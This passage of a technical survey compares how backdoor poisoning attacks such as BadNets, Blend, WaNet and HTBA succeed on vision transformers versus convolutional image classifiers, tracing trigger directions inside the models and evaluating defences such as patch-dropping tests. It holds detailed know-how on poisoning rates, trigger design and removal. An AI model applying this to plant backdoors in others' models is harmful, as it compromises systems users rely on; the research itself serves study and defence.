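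Blend can work very well on a vision transformer. Karayalçin and colleagues analysed trained ViT-B/16 models published with *BackdoorBench*. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, Blend reached an ASR of 99.5% at a poisoning rate of 5%, while BadNets reached only 78.7%. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite order on DeiT with the fainter overlay, so the rule that transformers are weak against stamps and strong against overlays does not hold across settings.

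### WaNet and the loss of clean accuracy

The WaNet results from Doan and colleagues don't show which architecture is easier to backdoor, because nearly all the attack success rates are close to 100%. On TinyImageNet, the rates were 99.99% for ViT and 99.98% for ResNet-18, a difference of about one test image in 10,000. The lowest rate for any network on any of the three datasets was 98.3%.

In CIFAR-10 tests by Tajalli and colleagues, WaNet's attack success rate on ViT-Small was only 22.1% at a 5% poisoning rate, far below its rate on ResNet-18. Doan and colleagues reported 99.98% on ViT with the same dataset. Both groups used WaNet against a vision transformer, so most of the difference between their results must come from something other than the basic architecture. Possible causes include model size, pretraining, poisoning rate and warp strength.

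On TinyImageNet, ViT's clean accuracy was 86.46% after the BadNets attack but 77.48% after WaNet, a difference of 9 points. The difference was 5 points for BiT, a convolutional network, 4 for DeiT, a transformer, and less than half a point for ResNet-18. These results don't show that WaNet damages transformers in particular. The three networks that lost several points, ViT, BiT and DeiT, were also the most accurate under BadNets.

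This comparison is between two attacks, not between an attacked model and a clean one. Doan and colleagues say that the attacked transformers were about as accurate as benign models, but one of their defence experiments suggests otherwise for this case. After they removed the images that their method flagged as carrying the BadNets stamp and retrained ViT, it scored 85.57% on TinyImageNet, so 77.48% is a real loss.

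The BackdoorBench models show a similar loss. At a 10% poisoning rate on TinyImageNet, the ViT-B/16 with a WaNet backdoor had a clean accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 75.2% and 76.2% for models with two other backdoors. When Karayalçin and colleagues edited the WaNet model's weights to remove the backdoor, the ASR fell from 99.5% to 0.7%, but clean accuracy stayed low at 61.6%. Training had therefore left the whole model worse at its normal task, and the loss was not simply due to the backdoor firing on clean images by mistake.

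Convolutional networks show the same loss of clean accuracy in this comparison by Wang and colleagues, which used BackdoorBench attacks at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Dataset and network | BadNets | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds, ResNet-18 | 86.9% | 66.5% |
| Dog breeds, VGG19 | 91.6% | 75.6% |
| FOOD-11, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 67.1% |
| FOOD-11, VGG19 | 86.0% | 60.7% |

The drop in clean accuracy is thus real but not specific to transformers. It seems to depend on WaNet and on the difficulty of the dataset, because ViT lost only about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and nothing on GTSRB in the tests by Doan and colleagues. The attacker's control over training only partly explains the drop. WaNet and BppAttack both control training and both had low clean accuracy in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but Input-Aware, which also controls training, scored 86.0% on the dog breeds with ResNet-18, almost the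 same as BadNets.

### A ranking from frozen networks

Subramanya and colleagues concluded that ViT is the least robust of seven architectures and ResMLP the most. ResMLP cuts the image into tokens as ViT does, but mixes information between them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. The comparison also included PatchConv, a convolutional network with a single attention step at the end.

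For each test, they chose a source class and a target class and added 600 poisoned images to ImageNet. They then added the trigger to validation images from the source class and measured how many the network classified as the target. The figures below are averages over ten pairs of classes. Besides BadNets and WaNet, they tested the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack (HTBA). This clean-label attack alters target-class images so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of a source image with the trigger added. The trigger itself never appears in training.

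| Network | BadNets ASR | HTBA ASR | WaNet ASR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| CaiT | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
| VGG16 | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| PatchConv | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| ResMLP | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

ViT was the most vulnerable network to BadNets and WaNet, but CaiT was more vulnerable than ViT to HTBA and on average. ResMLP had the lowest attack success rate for BadNets and HTBA, and VGG16 had the lowest for WaNet. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each figure is based on only about 500 images. Small differences, such as ViT's lead of less than 1 point over CaiT on BadNets, therefore mean little. The gap between ViT and ResMLP on BadNets is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

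To isolate the effect of attention, Subramanya and colleagues replaced the attention layers in ViT-Small with the mixing layers from ResMLP and trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet. Without attention, the ASR fell from 69.0% to 54.4% for BadNets, from 56.2% to 37.4% for HTBA and from 27.4% to 20.4% for WaNet. This is better evidence than the ranking, because the two networks differ in only one component. However, clean accuracy also fell from 78.2% to 72.7%, so some of the robustness could come from the modified network's features being less sensitive in general.

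These experiments test how easily the last layer alone can learn a backdoor, not how easily the whole network can. Subramanya and colleagues froze all the other layers, which had been trained only on clean images, so the last layer could exploit a trigger only if the existing features already responded to it. A white or coloured stamp produces a clear response in most networks, but a slight warp produces a weak one because networks that classify well have learned to treat a slightly bent object as the same object. This would explain why WaNet's ASR on ViT was only 41.8% here but above 99% when Doan and colleagues fine-tuned the model.

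The poisoning rate of 0.05% is also larger than it sounds, because the poisoned images all get the same label. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, so 600 extra images make up nearly a third of those with the target label.

### What happens with fewer poisoned images

BackdoorBench, which covers four networks, four datasets and five poisoning rates, provides more recent evidence on vision transformers at lower poisoning rates. In 2026, Karayalçin and colleagues selected 48 of its ViT-B/16 models, trained at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Of these, 33 had an ASR of at least 90%. Some of the models trained at the 1% rate had an ASR of only about 40% to 70%.

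On CIFAR-100, the ASR of BadNets rose from 39.5% at a 1% poisoning rate to 78.7% at 5% and 85.8% at 10%. At 1%, the attacker had altered 500 of the 50,000 training images, more than four times the 115 that Chen and colleagues used to plant a Blend backdoor in a convolutional face-recognition network. The two experiments differ in almost every other way, but the 1% result shows that a standard stamp can fail on a vision transformer more often than it succeeds.

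LF (low-frequency) is a distributed trigger that adds a smooth, faint pattern to the whole image. Its ASR was below 5% on every ViT that Karayalçin and colleagues could download from BackdoorBench, so they left it out of their analysis.

Failures like these lend some support to the claim that attacks built for convolutional networks transfer poorly to vision transformers, but it is wrong as a general claim. Zheng, Lou and Jiang made it in 2023 when they introduced TrojViT, an attack that combines a patch trigger with changes to a small number of the model's parameters in memory. BadNets, Blend and WaNet all predate the first backdoor studies on ViTs, and each has reached an ASR above 98% on at least one ViT.

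The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that some attacks that work on convolutional networks transfer poorly to vision transformers. The faint overlay on DeiT and WaNet on ViT-Small both had an ASR of around 20%, while the ASR on a convolutional network in the same experiment was near 95% or higher. The results for LF and for BadNets at 1% are weaker evidence, because a low ASR on a transformer indicates poor transfer only if the attack works on a convolutional network under the same conditions.

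Triggers designed for transformers offer a greater advantage over ordinary ones when the attacker can poison only a few images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, an ordinary white square had an ASR of 96% on DeiT, so the 100% that Yuan and colleagues reached with a stamp optimised to attract the model's attention was only a small improvement. Deng and Zhou note that the same stamp also reached 100% at a poisoning rate of 1%, after a single epoch. However, the attacker needs the victim's pretrained model to make this stamp, but not to use BadNets.

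### No sound comparison for SIG

None of these groups compared how SIG performs on a vision transformer and on a convolutional network. Doan and colleagues mention SIG as an existing trigger, but the distributed triggers they tested were WaNet and ReFool, which adds a faint reflection. Karayalçin and colleagues chose their attacks based on which trained models they could download, and did not include SIG.

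Results for similar triggers do not settle how well SIG works on vision transformers. SIG, Blend and LF each apply a single pattern across the whole of every image. On ViT-B/16, Blend worked almost perfectly and LF hardly worked at all. SIG's wave is smooth, like LF's pattern, but it can also be fairly strong, with changes of 20 to 40 levels in the published attacks.

BackdoorBench classes SIG as a clean-label attack, which limits its poisoning rate to 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. At 1% on CIFAR-100, BadNets reached an ASR of only 39.5% on ViT-B/16, even with the advantage of changed labels. A low ASR for SIG at that rate would therefore be weak evidence that a transformer detects the wave poorly. A fair comparison would need a dataset with few classes and a convolutional network trained on the same poisoned images.

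### Differences that have nothing to do with architecture

Pretraining is hard to equalise across architectures. Doan and colleagues pretrained all their networks on ImageNet-21k (about 14 million images), so they avoided comparing a pretrained ViT with a ResNet that started from random weights. Yuan and colleagues used the official DeiT and ResNet models, which were trained differently. DeiT's training relies on heavy augmentation (random changes to the training images), and this may affect how strongly a model responds to a faint overlay. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation also differed between their architectures, and regard comparisons among the transformers as cleaner.

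Training length can reverse a conclusion. Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-S and Swin-S on TinyImageNet at a 10% poisoning rate, using 5 epochs for BadNets but 20 for WaNet to get a high ASR. If they had stopped both after 5, WaNet would presumably have looked much less effective. A test with a fixed number of epochs partly measures how fast a network learns a trigger, which matters little to an attacker whose victim trains for longer.

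Augmentation during the attack affects some triggers more than others. A common method for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border to each image and then crops a random 32-by-32 window. If the attacker puts a 3-by-3 stamp in the corner of the image, the whole stamp survives in only 31% of crops and disappears in 40%. An overlay or a warp loses only a strip along the edge. For a transformer, the crop also shifts the stamp relative to the token grid. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, this shift was enough to lower the ASR on DeiT.

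Two BadNets experiments with the same stamp and the same ViT can give the transformer quite different inputs, because resizing can change how the stamp aligns with the tokens from one dataset to the next. A 3-by-3 stamp in the corner of an enlarged CIFAR-10 image covers one token completely and spills into three others. On TinyImageNet, the same stamp becomes only 10.5 pixels wide and fills about 43% of one token.

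Architectures can differ visibly only at intermediate poisoning rates and trigger strengths. Every network approaches 100% ASR when many images are poisoned and the trigger is strong, and every network may fail to learn the backdoor when too few images are poisoned or the trigger is too faint. The range between these extremes can be narrow. For the faint overlay on DeiT, doubling the blend ratio raised the ASR from 21% to over 90%.

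Attack success rate (ASR) can differ more between two convolutional networks than it does in most comparisons of ViTs and ResNets. Wang and colleagues tested WaNet on FOOD-11 at a 5% poisoning rate and found an ASR of 34.9% on ResNet-18 and 94.0% on VGG19. On the dog breeds, the ASRs were 99.6% and 97.1%. They used a higher learning rate for ResNet-18 on both datasets, so the gap on FOOD-11 may not come from the architecture. If they had tested only ResNet-18 and a ViT on FOOD-11, a high ASR on the ViT would have looked like a weakness of transformers.

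## What does each trigger do inside a vision transformer?

Two triggers can both reach an ASR near 100% and still work differently inside the network. In a standard vision transformer, information about any trigger has to pass from the image tokens to the [CLS] token before it can change the model's output. Researchers have traced this path in trained models for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. For SIG, there is only an algebraic prediction that no experiment has tested.

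### What changes in the tokens

A 3-by-3 corner stamp on an enlarged CIFAR-10 image touches 4 of the 196 image tokens, covering one completely, 31% of each of two others and 10% of the fourth. The other 192 tokens start with the same vectors as in the clean image. Blend, SIG and WaNet can change all 196.

The change within each token follows from the formulas for the triggers. Let x be the token's 768 pixel values, x′ the same pixels after the attacker adds the trigger, and E the linear embedding. The position embedding is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the token's first vector changes by (x′ − x)E. This gives:

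| Trigger | Change in a token's first vector | How it depends on the image |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | (m·(k − x))E | Zero outside the stamp; under it, the original content disappears |
| Blend | α(k − x)E | A fixed part, αkE, minus a small share of the original |
| SIG | vE | Not at all, apart from clipping |
| WaNet | (w − x)E, where w holds the warped pixels | Entirely |

Here m, k and v are the parts of the mask, pattern and wave that fall within the token, and m multiplies each pixel separately.

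For a small warp, the change w − x depends on how quickly brightness varies around each pixel. If the warp moves the sampling point by a pixels horizontally and b pixels vertically, the pixel changes by roughly

a × (horizontal brightness gradient) + b × (vertical brightness gradient)

where a gradient is the change in brightness per pixel. A shift of 0.24 pixels across an edge that rises by 100 levels per pixel adds 24 levels. If the edge falls by 100 levels instead, the same shift subtracts 24.

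The triggers also differ in the average change they make to the embedding over many images. Because the embedding is linear, this equals the change the trigger would make to the embedding of the average image, x̄. For SIG it is vE, and for Blend it is α(k − x̄)E, which is usually substantial. For WaNet it is the effect of warping x̄. Rising and falling edges cancel out across thousands of photographs, so x̄ is a smooth blur that the warp barely alters. One fixed set of vectors can therefore imitate a static trigger at the start of the network, but not a warp.

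These results come from algebra, not from measurements on trained models. They describe only the input to the first block, and later layers can amplify a small change or suppress a large one.

### Finding the trigger's direction and removing it

In March 2026, Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether a single direction in the residual stream controls the backdoor. They used ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench and assumed full knowledge of the trigger. They ran pairs of images through each model, one clean (x) and one with the trigger (x_t), and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer l:

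rˡ = average of (x_tˡ − xˡ)

They computed this in two versions, one using only the [CLS] token's vector (768 entries) and the other joining the vectors of all 197 tokens (151,296 entries).

The average difference rˡ could be a by-product of the trigger, so the researchers tested whether it affected the prediction using *activation steering*, which changes a model's activations but not its weights. They added rˡ to the activations of clean images and counted how many the model then assigned to the target class. They also subtracted rˡ from the activations of triggered images and measured *recovered accuracy*, the share that the model assigned to their true class.

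Their other intervention edited the weights. They first chose the layer where the combined effect of adding and subtracting the direction rose most from the layer before. Let r̂ be the direction at that layer, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

These matrices are the embedding matrix and the output matrix of each attention and MLP layer. Multiplying W_new on the left by r̂ᵀ gives r̂ᵀW − r̂ᵀW = 0, so the new matrix's output has no component along r̂ for any input.

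The table averages the results over the 33 models that had an ASR of at least 90% before any intervention.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| ASR before | 97.6% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Clean images sent to target class by adding the direction to [CLS] | 59.3% | 62.1% | 89.0% | 67.6% |
| The same, all tokens | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
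| Recovered accuracy after subtracting it from [CLS] | 22.8% | 19.7% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| The same, all tokens | 70.6% | 39.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| ASR after weight removal | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Recovered accuracy after weight removal | 84.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% | 64.7% |
| Clean accuracy, before and after weight removal | 95.4%, 93.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% | 70.7%, 70.4% | 82.8%, 82.0% |

Steering turned the backdoor on more reliably than off. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the strength of the added vector or steer several layers at once, so better results may be possible. Editing the weights had a much stronger effect, cutting the mean ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% while lowering clean accuracy by less than 1 point. Recovered accuracy stayed below clean accuracy, partly because the trigger can hide or distort the object.

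Removing the direction was least effective for Blend on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9% at a poisoning rate of 5%. The ASR of every other attack fell below 5%, so Blend accounts for most of the 6.7% that remained on average. Every token receives a different piece of the Hello Kitty picture, and the model may pass several separate signals to [CLS], only one of which the edit removes. That would not explain why removal worked for Blend on CIFAR-10, and the paper does not explain the difference.

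Weight removal also seems to make the model worse at recognising clean images of the target class, which is another reason for caution. The tables in the paper's appendix list a recall figure that appears to be the share of these images the model still recognises. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, weight removal lowered it from 91% to 70% for BadNets, from 75% to 14% for WaNet, and from 90% to 0% for TrojanNN, a patch trigger with an optimised pattern. Overall clean accuracy barely reflects this loss because the target class makes up only 1% of the test images.

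A model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero, even if it still detects the trigger perfectly. Its recovered accuracy can also be high, because the triggered images all come from other classes. For WaNet and TrojanNN on CIFAR-100, the removed direction therefore seems to represent the target class as well as the trigger. The experiments are good evidence that most of these backdoors depend on a single direction, but not that this direction represents only the trigger.

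### How early the trigger reaches the [CLS] token

Steering at one layer at a time shows where the model first represents the trigger in a usable form. In the CIFAR-100 models with a 10% poisoning rate, Karayalçin and colleagues found that the all-token direction for static triggers worked best in the earliest layers. This is expected algebraically, because adding the average change to a clean image's tokens nearly recreates the triggered image. High ASR at this stage shows that the backdoor responds to this near copy, but not that the model has already combined the pieces of the trigger into one signal.

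With WaNet, the all-token direction did not reach the usual ASR in the early layers, which also fits the algebra, since the average change is close to zero at the start. The direction also fell short in the early layers with Input-Aware, which generates a different pattern for each image, and with BPP, the trigger from *BppAttack*, which reduces the number of colour levels.

Steering only the [CLS] token had almost no effect in the early layers for any trigger. The attack success rate then rose sharply over two or three layers. This rise came earlier for WaNet, BPP and SSBA than for static triggers. For SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that varies from image to image, it began at layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets. The other attacks also behaved similarly across datasets.

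Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model has to detect each trigger. WaNet's warp leaves small traces that the model can detect in each token separately, so many tokens can send [CLS] the same signal. To recognise Blend's Hello Kitty image, the model must first detect parts in separate tokens, such as an ear and a whisker, and then combine them. A BadNets stamp covers only a few token positions. This explanation is plausible, but the steering results show only when the signal arrives, not how the model detects the trigger.

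A vision transformer can detect a stamp outside its trained position, as Deng and Zhou's moved squares showed. *PASTA* (2026) reports that a one-token stamp trained in one position still activates the backdoor from neighbouring tokens, and that training with the stamp in several positions extends this range. All tokens share the same embedding weights, so a moved stamp differs from the original only in its position embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby tokens tend to have similar position embeddings, which may be why the effect is strongest close to the original position.

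To test their findings beyond ViT-B/16, Karayalçin and colleagues planted BadNets and WaNet in DeiT-S and Swin-S using TinyImageNet. Swin has no [CLS] token, so they used the average of all its tokens instead. For BadNets, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, while steering [CLS] or the average worked only in the last few. For WaNet, steering all tokens began to work a few layers in, and steering [CLS] or the average around the middle of the network.

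The order is thus the same in three architectures, even though Swin restricts attention to local windows. However, the WaNet versions of DeiT-S and Swin-S trained for longer than the BadNets versions, which might change where the model represents a trigger. A comparison with equal training would remove this difference. The early traces of WaNet also let the researchers detect the backdoor from the weights alone.

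### Adversarial perturbations that imitate the warp

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a model misclassify it. Unlike a backdoor trigger, it does not require the attacker to poison the training data. Karayalçin and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the model's loss while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, in this case 8 levels out of 255.

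To test whether PGD would happen to find the backdoor, they measured how each perturbation changed the image's [CLS] vector at every layer, then took the cosine similarity between this change and the trigger direction. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite.

For WaNet on CIFAR-100, at a 10% poisoning rate, the model classified 128 of 3,200 perturbed images as the target class. At layer 6, the mean similarity to the trigger direction was 0.68 for these images and −0.13 for the others. In the 128 images, the perturbation had thus shifted the [CLS] vector in much the same direction as WaNet's warp would. On TinyImageNet, the mean similarities at the same layer and poisoning rate were 0.63 and 0.07.

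With BadNets on CIFAR-100, the model assigned 243 perturbed images to the target class, more than with WaNet, but their similarity was only 0.05 at layer 6 and 0.29 at layer 11. Most of them apparently reached the class in some other way. With Blend, the model assigned only 7 images to the target class, fewer than the 32 or so that an even split among 100 classes would give.

The limit on pixel changes could explain this. PGD can change each pixel by only 8 levels, so it cannot produce a bright stamp or a clear overlay, but it can reproduce some of the small changes a warp makes. Faintness alone does not guarantee an overlap, though. SSBA is also faint, yet on CIFAR-100 only 2 of 3,200 perturbed images were classified as its target class, compared with 2,224 on TinyImageNet at the same poisoning rate.

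The overlap for WaNet was also much weaker on CIFAR-10. PGD sent 1,203 of the 3,200 images to the target class, but their mean similarity at layer 7 was 0.21. With only ten classes, an image can easily land in the target class for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The number of images PGD sends to a class is therefore a poor measure of how often it uses the trigger direction.

The researchers also started from triggered images and used PGD to push the model away from the target class. On CIFAR-100, roughly a fifth to a half of the images returned to their original class, depending on the attack. The perturbations now tended to reverse the trigger direction. The next table gives the mean similarity for images that returned to their original class, on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate.

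| Layer | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.30 |
| 6 | −0.13 | −0.21 | −0.73 |
| 7 | −0.19 | −0.47 | −0.81 |
| 8 | −0.16 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| 9 | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.82 |
| 10 | −0.85 | −0.96 | −0.78 |
| 11 | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.71 |

The similarity is already strongly negative at layer 6 for WaNet, but only around layer 8 or 9 for Blend and at layer 10 for BadNets. Steering gave the same order; it is a different measurement but uses the same trigger directions. At a 1% poisoning rate, WaNet's value on CIFAR-10 never went below −0.27, so the early signal depends on how the model has learned the warp as well as on the warp itself.

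The values in late layers are strongly negative for every trigger, and often for images that did not return to their original class. Near the output, the trigger direction may mostly encode a preference for the target class, which any perturbation that moves an image out of that class would have to reverse. The earlier layers are better evidence of how the model represents the trigger itself.

### A prediction for SIG

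Karayalçin and colleagues did not test SIG, but algebraically it falls between Blend and WaNet. Like Blend, SIG is a static trigger, so an all-token direction should work from the first layer, but SIG's effect on the tokens is much more repetitive than Blend's.

With f = 6, the wave completes six cycles across 14 columns of tokens, or 3/7 of a cycle per token. The pattern repeats after seven columns. The 196 tokens therefore receive only seven different vectors, and each occurs in 28 tokens. These seven vectors are also closely related, because a shifted sine wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine:

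sin(θ + φ) = cos φ · sin θ + sin φ · cos θ

So the seven vectors all lie in one plane of the 768-dimensional space. With Blend, by contrast, each of the 196 tokens gets its own piece of the picture.

If WaNet reaches [CLS] early because the model can detect it in each token separately, SIG should arrive early too. The same two features, a sine and a cosine, would reveal its wave anywhere in the image. But if static triggers arrive late for some other reason, SIG should behave like Blend. Steering a transformer that has a SIG backdoor would test the proposed explanation and fill a gap in the results.

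Clean-label training complicates the prediction because the wave appears only on training images that already belong to the target class. The average difference between clean and triggered images might therefore be weaker or overlap more with the features of that class. A researcher could separate the effect of the wave from that of the labeling by training one model with the original labels and another with changed labels.

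### Where attention goes

Information reaches [CLS] only through attention, so a trigger may be visible in attention maps. Yuan and colleagues averaged the attention maps of all layers in DeiT-T. When a white square filled exactly one token, attention to that token rose significantly. The maps showed no effective change when the square straddled several tokens or when the trigger was the Hello Kitty overlay.

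The misaligned square still had an ASR of 91% on DeiT-T, so a backdoor can work without drawing a noticeable share of the average attention. A trigger needs to change the [CLS] vector in the right direction, and a token with modest attention can do this if the vector it contributes is large or distinctive. Averaging over all layers can also hide a strong effect in a single layer.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, looked at the heads separately. For each head, they took the attention that [CLS] pays to the image tokens and scaled it to sum to one. They then measured how much the heads in a layer overlap, using the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads. They also measured how concentrated each head is, using its entropy:

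H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. Using natural logarithms, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 196 tokens has an entropy of 5.28, and one that spreads it evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 1.39.

On clean images, different attention heads attended to different places, and their attention was similarly concentrated. A patch trigger drew nearly all of them to the same spot, which the researchers call *complete attention hijacking*. A faint overlay produced *partial* hijacking, in which some heads spread their attention over most of the image while others focused on a few tokens. Both effects were usually strongest in the deeper layers. The partial effect may explain why Yuan and colleagues saw little change with an overlay, since averaging across heads can hide the difference between broad and narrow attention.

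To check this on many images, the researchers set a threshold for each measure at three standard deviations above its mean on clean images. Overlap between heads exceeded its threshold for 90% to 100% of the images with each of three patch triggers, but for none of the overlay images. Variation in entropy exceeded its threshold for 96% of the overlay images and 44% to 90% of the images with patch triggers, so uneven concentration is not unique to overlays.

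These four attacks use optimised patterns, so they are weak evidence of how a plain BadNets stamp or the original Blend behaves. One of the patch triggers is the stamp that Yuan and colleagues designed to attract attention. None of the four attacks warps the image.

TrojViT changes the classifier at the end of the model and leaves the attention layers unchanged, but the attention heads still converged on its trigger. A stamp can therefore capture attention in layers that have never learned a backdoor. High attention shows that the stamp stands out to the model, but it doesn't show that the attention layers associate the stamp with the target class.

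### Do interpretation maps separate transformers from convolutional networks?

Interpretation maps estimate which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction. Subramanya and colleagues argued that these maps reveal a patch trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. For ViT-Base, they used GradRollout, which weights attention by the gradient of the predicted class's score and combines the results across layers. For ResNet-50, they used Grad-CAM, which weights the features of a convolutional layer by a similar gradient.

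They tested the maps on HTBA, the clean-label attack whose trigger never appears during training. At test time, they pasted a 30-by-30-pixel stamp onto each image. In their examples, the brightest region of the ViT map fell on the stamp, while that of the ResNet map missed it, even though the attack had succeeded on every image shown. Covering the highlighted region also disabled far more attacks on ViT-Base than on ResNet-50, so the pattern held beyond these examples.

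The maps for the two networks were made with different methods, and Grad-CAM produces coarse maps. An earlier version of the work, *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), partly addresses this concern by also trying Full-Gradient on convolutional networks. Full-Gradient produces sharper maps by combining the importance of individual pixels and of units inside the network, but it also failed to find the stamp.

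But the finding does not extend to every patch trigger. *SoK* (2023) found that the maps of three backdoored convolutional networks, ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, shifted towards the trigger when it was present, while those of clean networks did not. AlexNet was an exception, but it had learned the backdoor poorly. Subramanya and colleagues themselves note that maps can find a BadNets trigger in a convolutional network when the trigger is visible in the training images.

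The evidence that maps reveal patch triggers in transformers but not in convolutional networks is therefore limited to HTBA on networks in which only the last layer was trained on poisoned data. ViT's attention weights were the same as a clean model's, and the poisoned layer affected the GradRollout maps only through the gradients. The maps may have highlighted the stamp because ViT's attention to it was already high. If the whole convolutional network is trained on visible stamps, it can learn features that respond to them, and the difference between the architectures may shrink or disappear.

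WaNet warps the whole image, so a heatmap has no single trigger region to highlight. When Subramanya and colleagues covered the region that the heatmap highlighted most in warped images, the attack success rate (ASR) on ViT-Base fell only slightly more than when they covered a random region.

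## Which triggers do defences catch in a vision transformer?

The defences with the best results on a vision transformer catch either stamps, like the one BadNets uses, or warps. A stamp sits in one place, so a defender can expose it by removing or covering parts of the image. WaNet's warp has no single location, but it can leave a trace in the early layers' weights that a defender can find without any images. Far fewer results exist for Blend, and the main papers on defending vision transformers give none for SIG.

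### Dropping and shuffling parts of the image

Doan and colleagues built a test that a defender can run on each image as it reaches a finished model. The defender cuts the image into a grid of squares, which need not match the model's tokens, and alters it many times in two ways. One alteration drops some of the squares at random, and the other shuffles them. (The paper's names for these are PatchDrop and PatchShuffle, where "patch" means any square of the image.) The defender then counts how often each alteration changes the predicted class. Over T random trials, the counts for an image x are

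F_d(x) = Σ 1[f(Dₜ(x)) ≠ f(x)]

F_s(x) = Σ 1[f(Sₜ(x)) ≠ f(x)]

Here Dₜ and Sₜ are the drop and the shuffle in trial t, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree.

The defender computes the same counts for a set of clean images (fewer than 1,000 in these experiments), then sets the threshold k_d at the 90th percentile of F_d and k_s at the 10th percentile of F_s. A new image is suspicious if F_d is above k_d, meaning its predicted class changes too often when squares are missing, or if F_s is below k_s, meaning its predicted class changes too rarely when squares are out of order.

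The dropping test targets patch triggers. Suppose a stamp lies within one square of an 8-by-8 grid, and each trial drops 6 of the 64 squares. Each trial then has about a 9% chance of removing the stamp, and when it does, the prediction usually returns to the true class. Over 24 trials, the chance of removing the stamp at least once is about 91%.

This works only if clean images keep their predicted class when they lose a few squares. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly even with almost half the image missing. The convolutional networks lost much more accuracy, so clean images are harder to tell apart from stamped ones with those networks.

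The shuffling test is meant to detect triggers spread across the image. Shuffling an image's squares breaks up the object, which often changes a ViT's prediction for a clean image. A trigger that covers the whole image still has a piece in every square, so the model may keep predicting the target class. Doan and colleagues saw this with ReFool, the attack that adds a faint reflection. Shuffling sharply reduced ViT's clean accuracy but only slightly reduced the ASR, whatever the size of the squares.

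The next table shows the results for BadNets. Each cell gives the share of triggered images the test caught, followed by the share of clean images it let through.

| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | BiT | ResNet-18 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.08%, 99.48% | 91.88%, 96.18% | 90.00%, 87.72% | 88.80%, 89.33% | 88.12%, 62.88% |
| GTSRB | 94.89%, 98.78% | 93.62%, 97.66% | 93.89%, 92.91% | 93.80%, 89.99% | 20.15%, 80.70% |
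| TinyImageNet | 95.80%, 64.75% | 95.80%, 64.73% | 98.60%, 42.64% | 99.00%, 56.48% | 81.30%, 20.51% |

On CIFAR-10, the test caught about nine in ten stamped images on every network. The networks differed mainly in false alarms, which affected 0.5% of clean images on ViT and 10.7% on ResNet-18. If one input in 100 carried the stamp, about 64% of the images flagged on ViT would be stamped, compared with 8% on ResNet-18.

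The test is much less practical on TinyImageNet, where it rejected more than a third of clean images on ViT. Doan and colleagues say that it wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images on transformers, but their table shows rates of at least 3% for both transformers on TinyImageNet and for DeiT on CIFAR-10.

The TinyImageNet figure is also higher than expected from the thresholds. Each should flag at most about 10% of clean images, so together they should flag no more than about 20%. A stricter threshold for dropping could explain the higher figure, because missing squares reduced ViT's clean accuracy more on this dataset than on the other two.

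The detection results cover only one distributed trigger, ReFool. On ViT, the test caught 84% to 91% of ReFool images, depending on the dataset, and let through 83% to 96% of clean ones. On ResNet-18, it caught 49% of ReFool images on CIFAR-10, 80% on GTSRB and 12% on TinyImageNet. Doan and colleagues also planted WaNet in these networks, but they give no detection rates for WaNet, Blend or SIG.

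The ReFool figures may not carry over to those three triggers. If a ViT detects WaNet's warp in each token separately, as the steering experiments suggest, most of the evidence should remain after shuffling. SIG's stripes would also remain inside each square, although they would no longer line up. Shuffling would scatter Blend's Hello Kitty overlay, and a model that needs the pieces in their usual places might stop recognising it. The shuffling test could then miss Blend, and dropping a few squares would leave most of the overlay in place.

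This method's test uses only predicted classes, so Karayalçin and colleagues are wrong to describe it as looking for outliers in attention maps. Their claim that it works well only for patch triggers is doubtful, because ReFool's reflection covers the whole image.

### Cleaning the training data

A company that trains its own model can use the same test to remove poisoned images from its training set. Doan and colleagues trained each network on the poisoned data for 50 epochs, ran the test on the training images, removed those it flagged, and trained the network again on the rest.

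The defender is assumed to have no clean images for setting the thresholds, so k_d is set to 0 and k_s to T. An image stays in the training set only if its predicted class never changes when squares are removed and always changes when they are shuffled.

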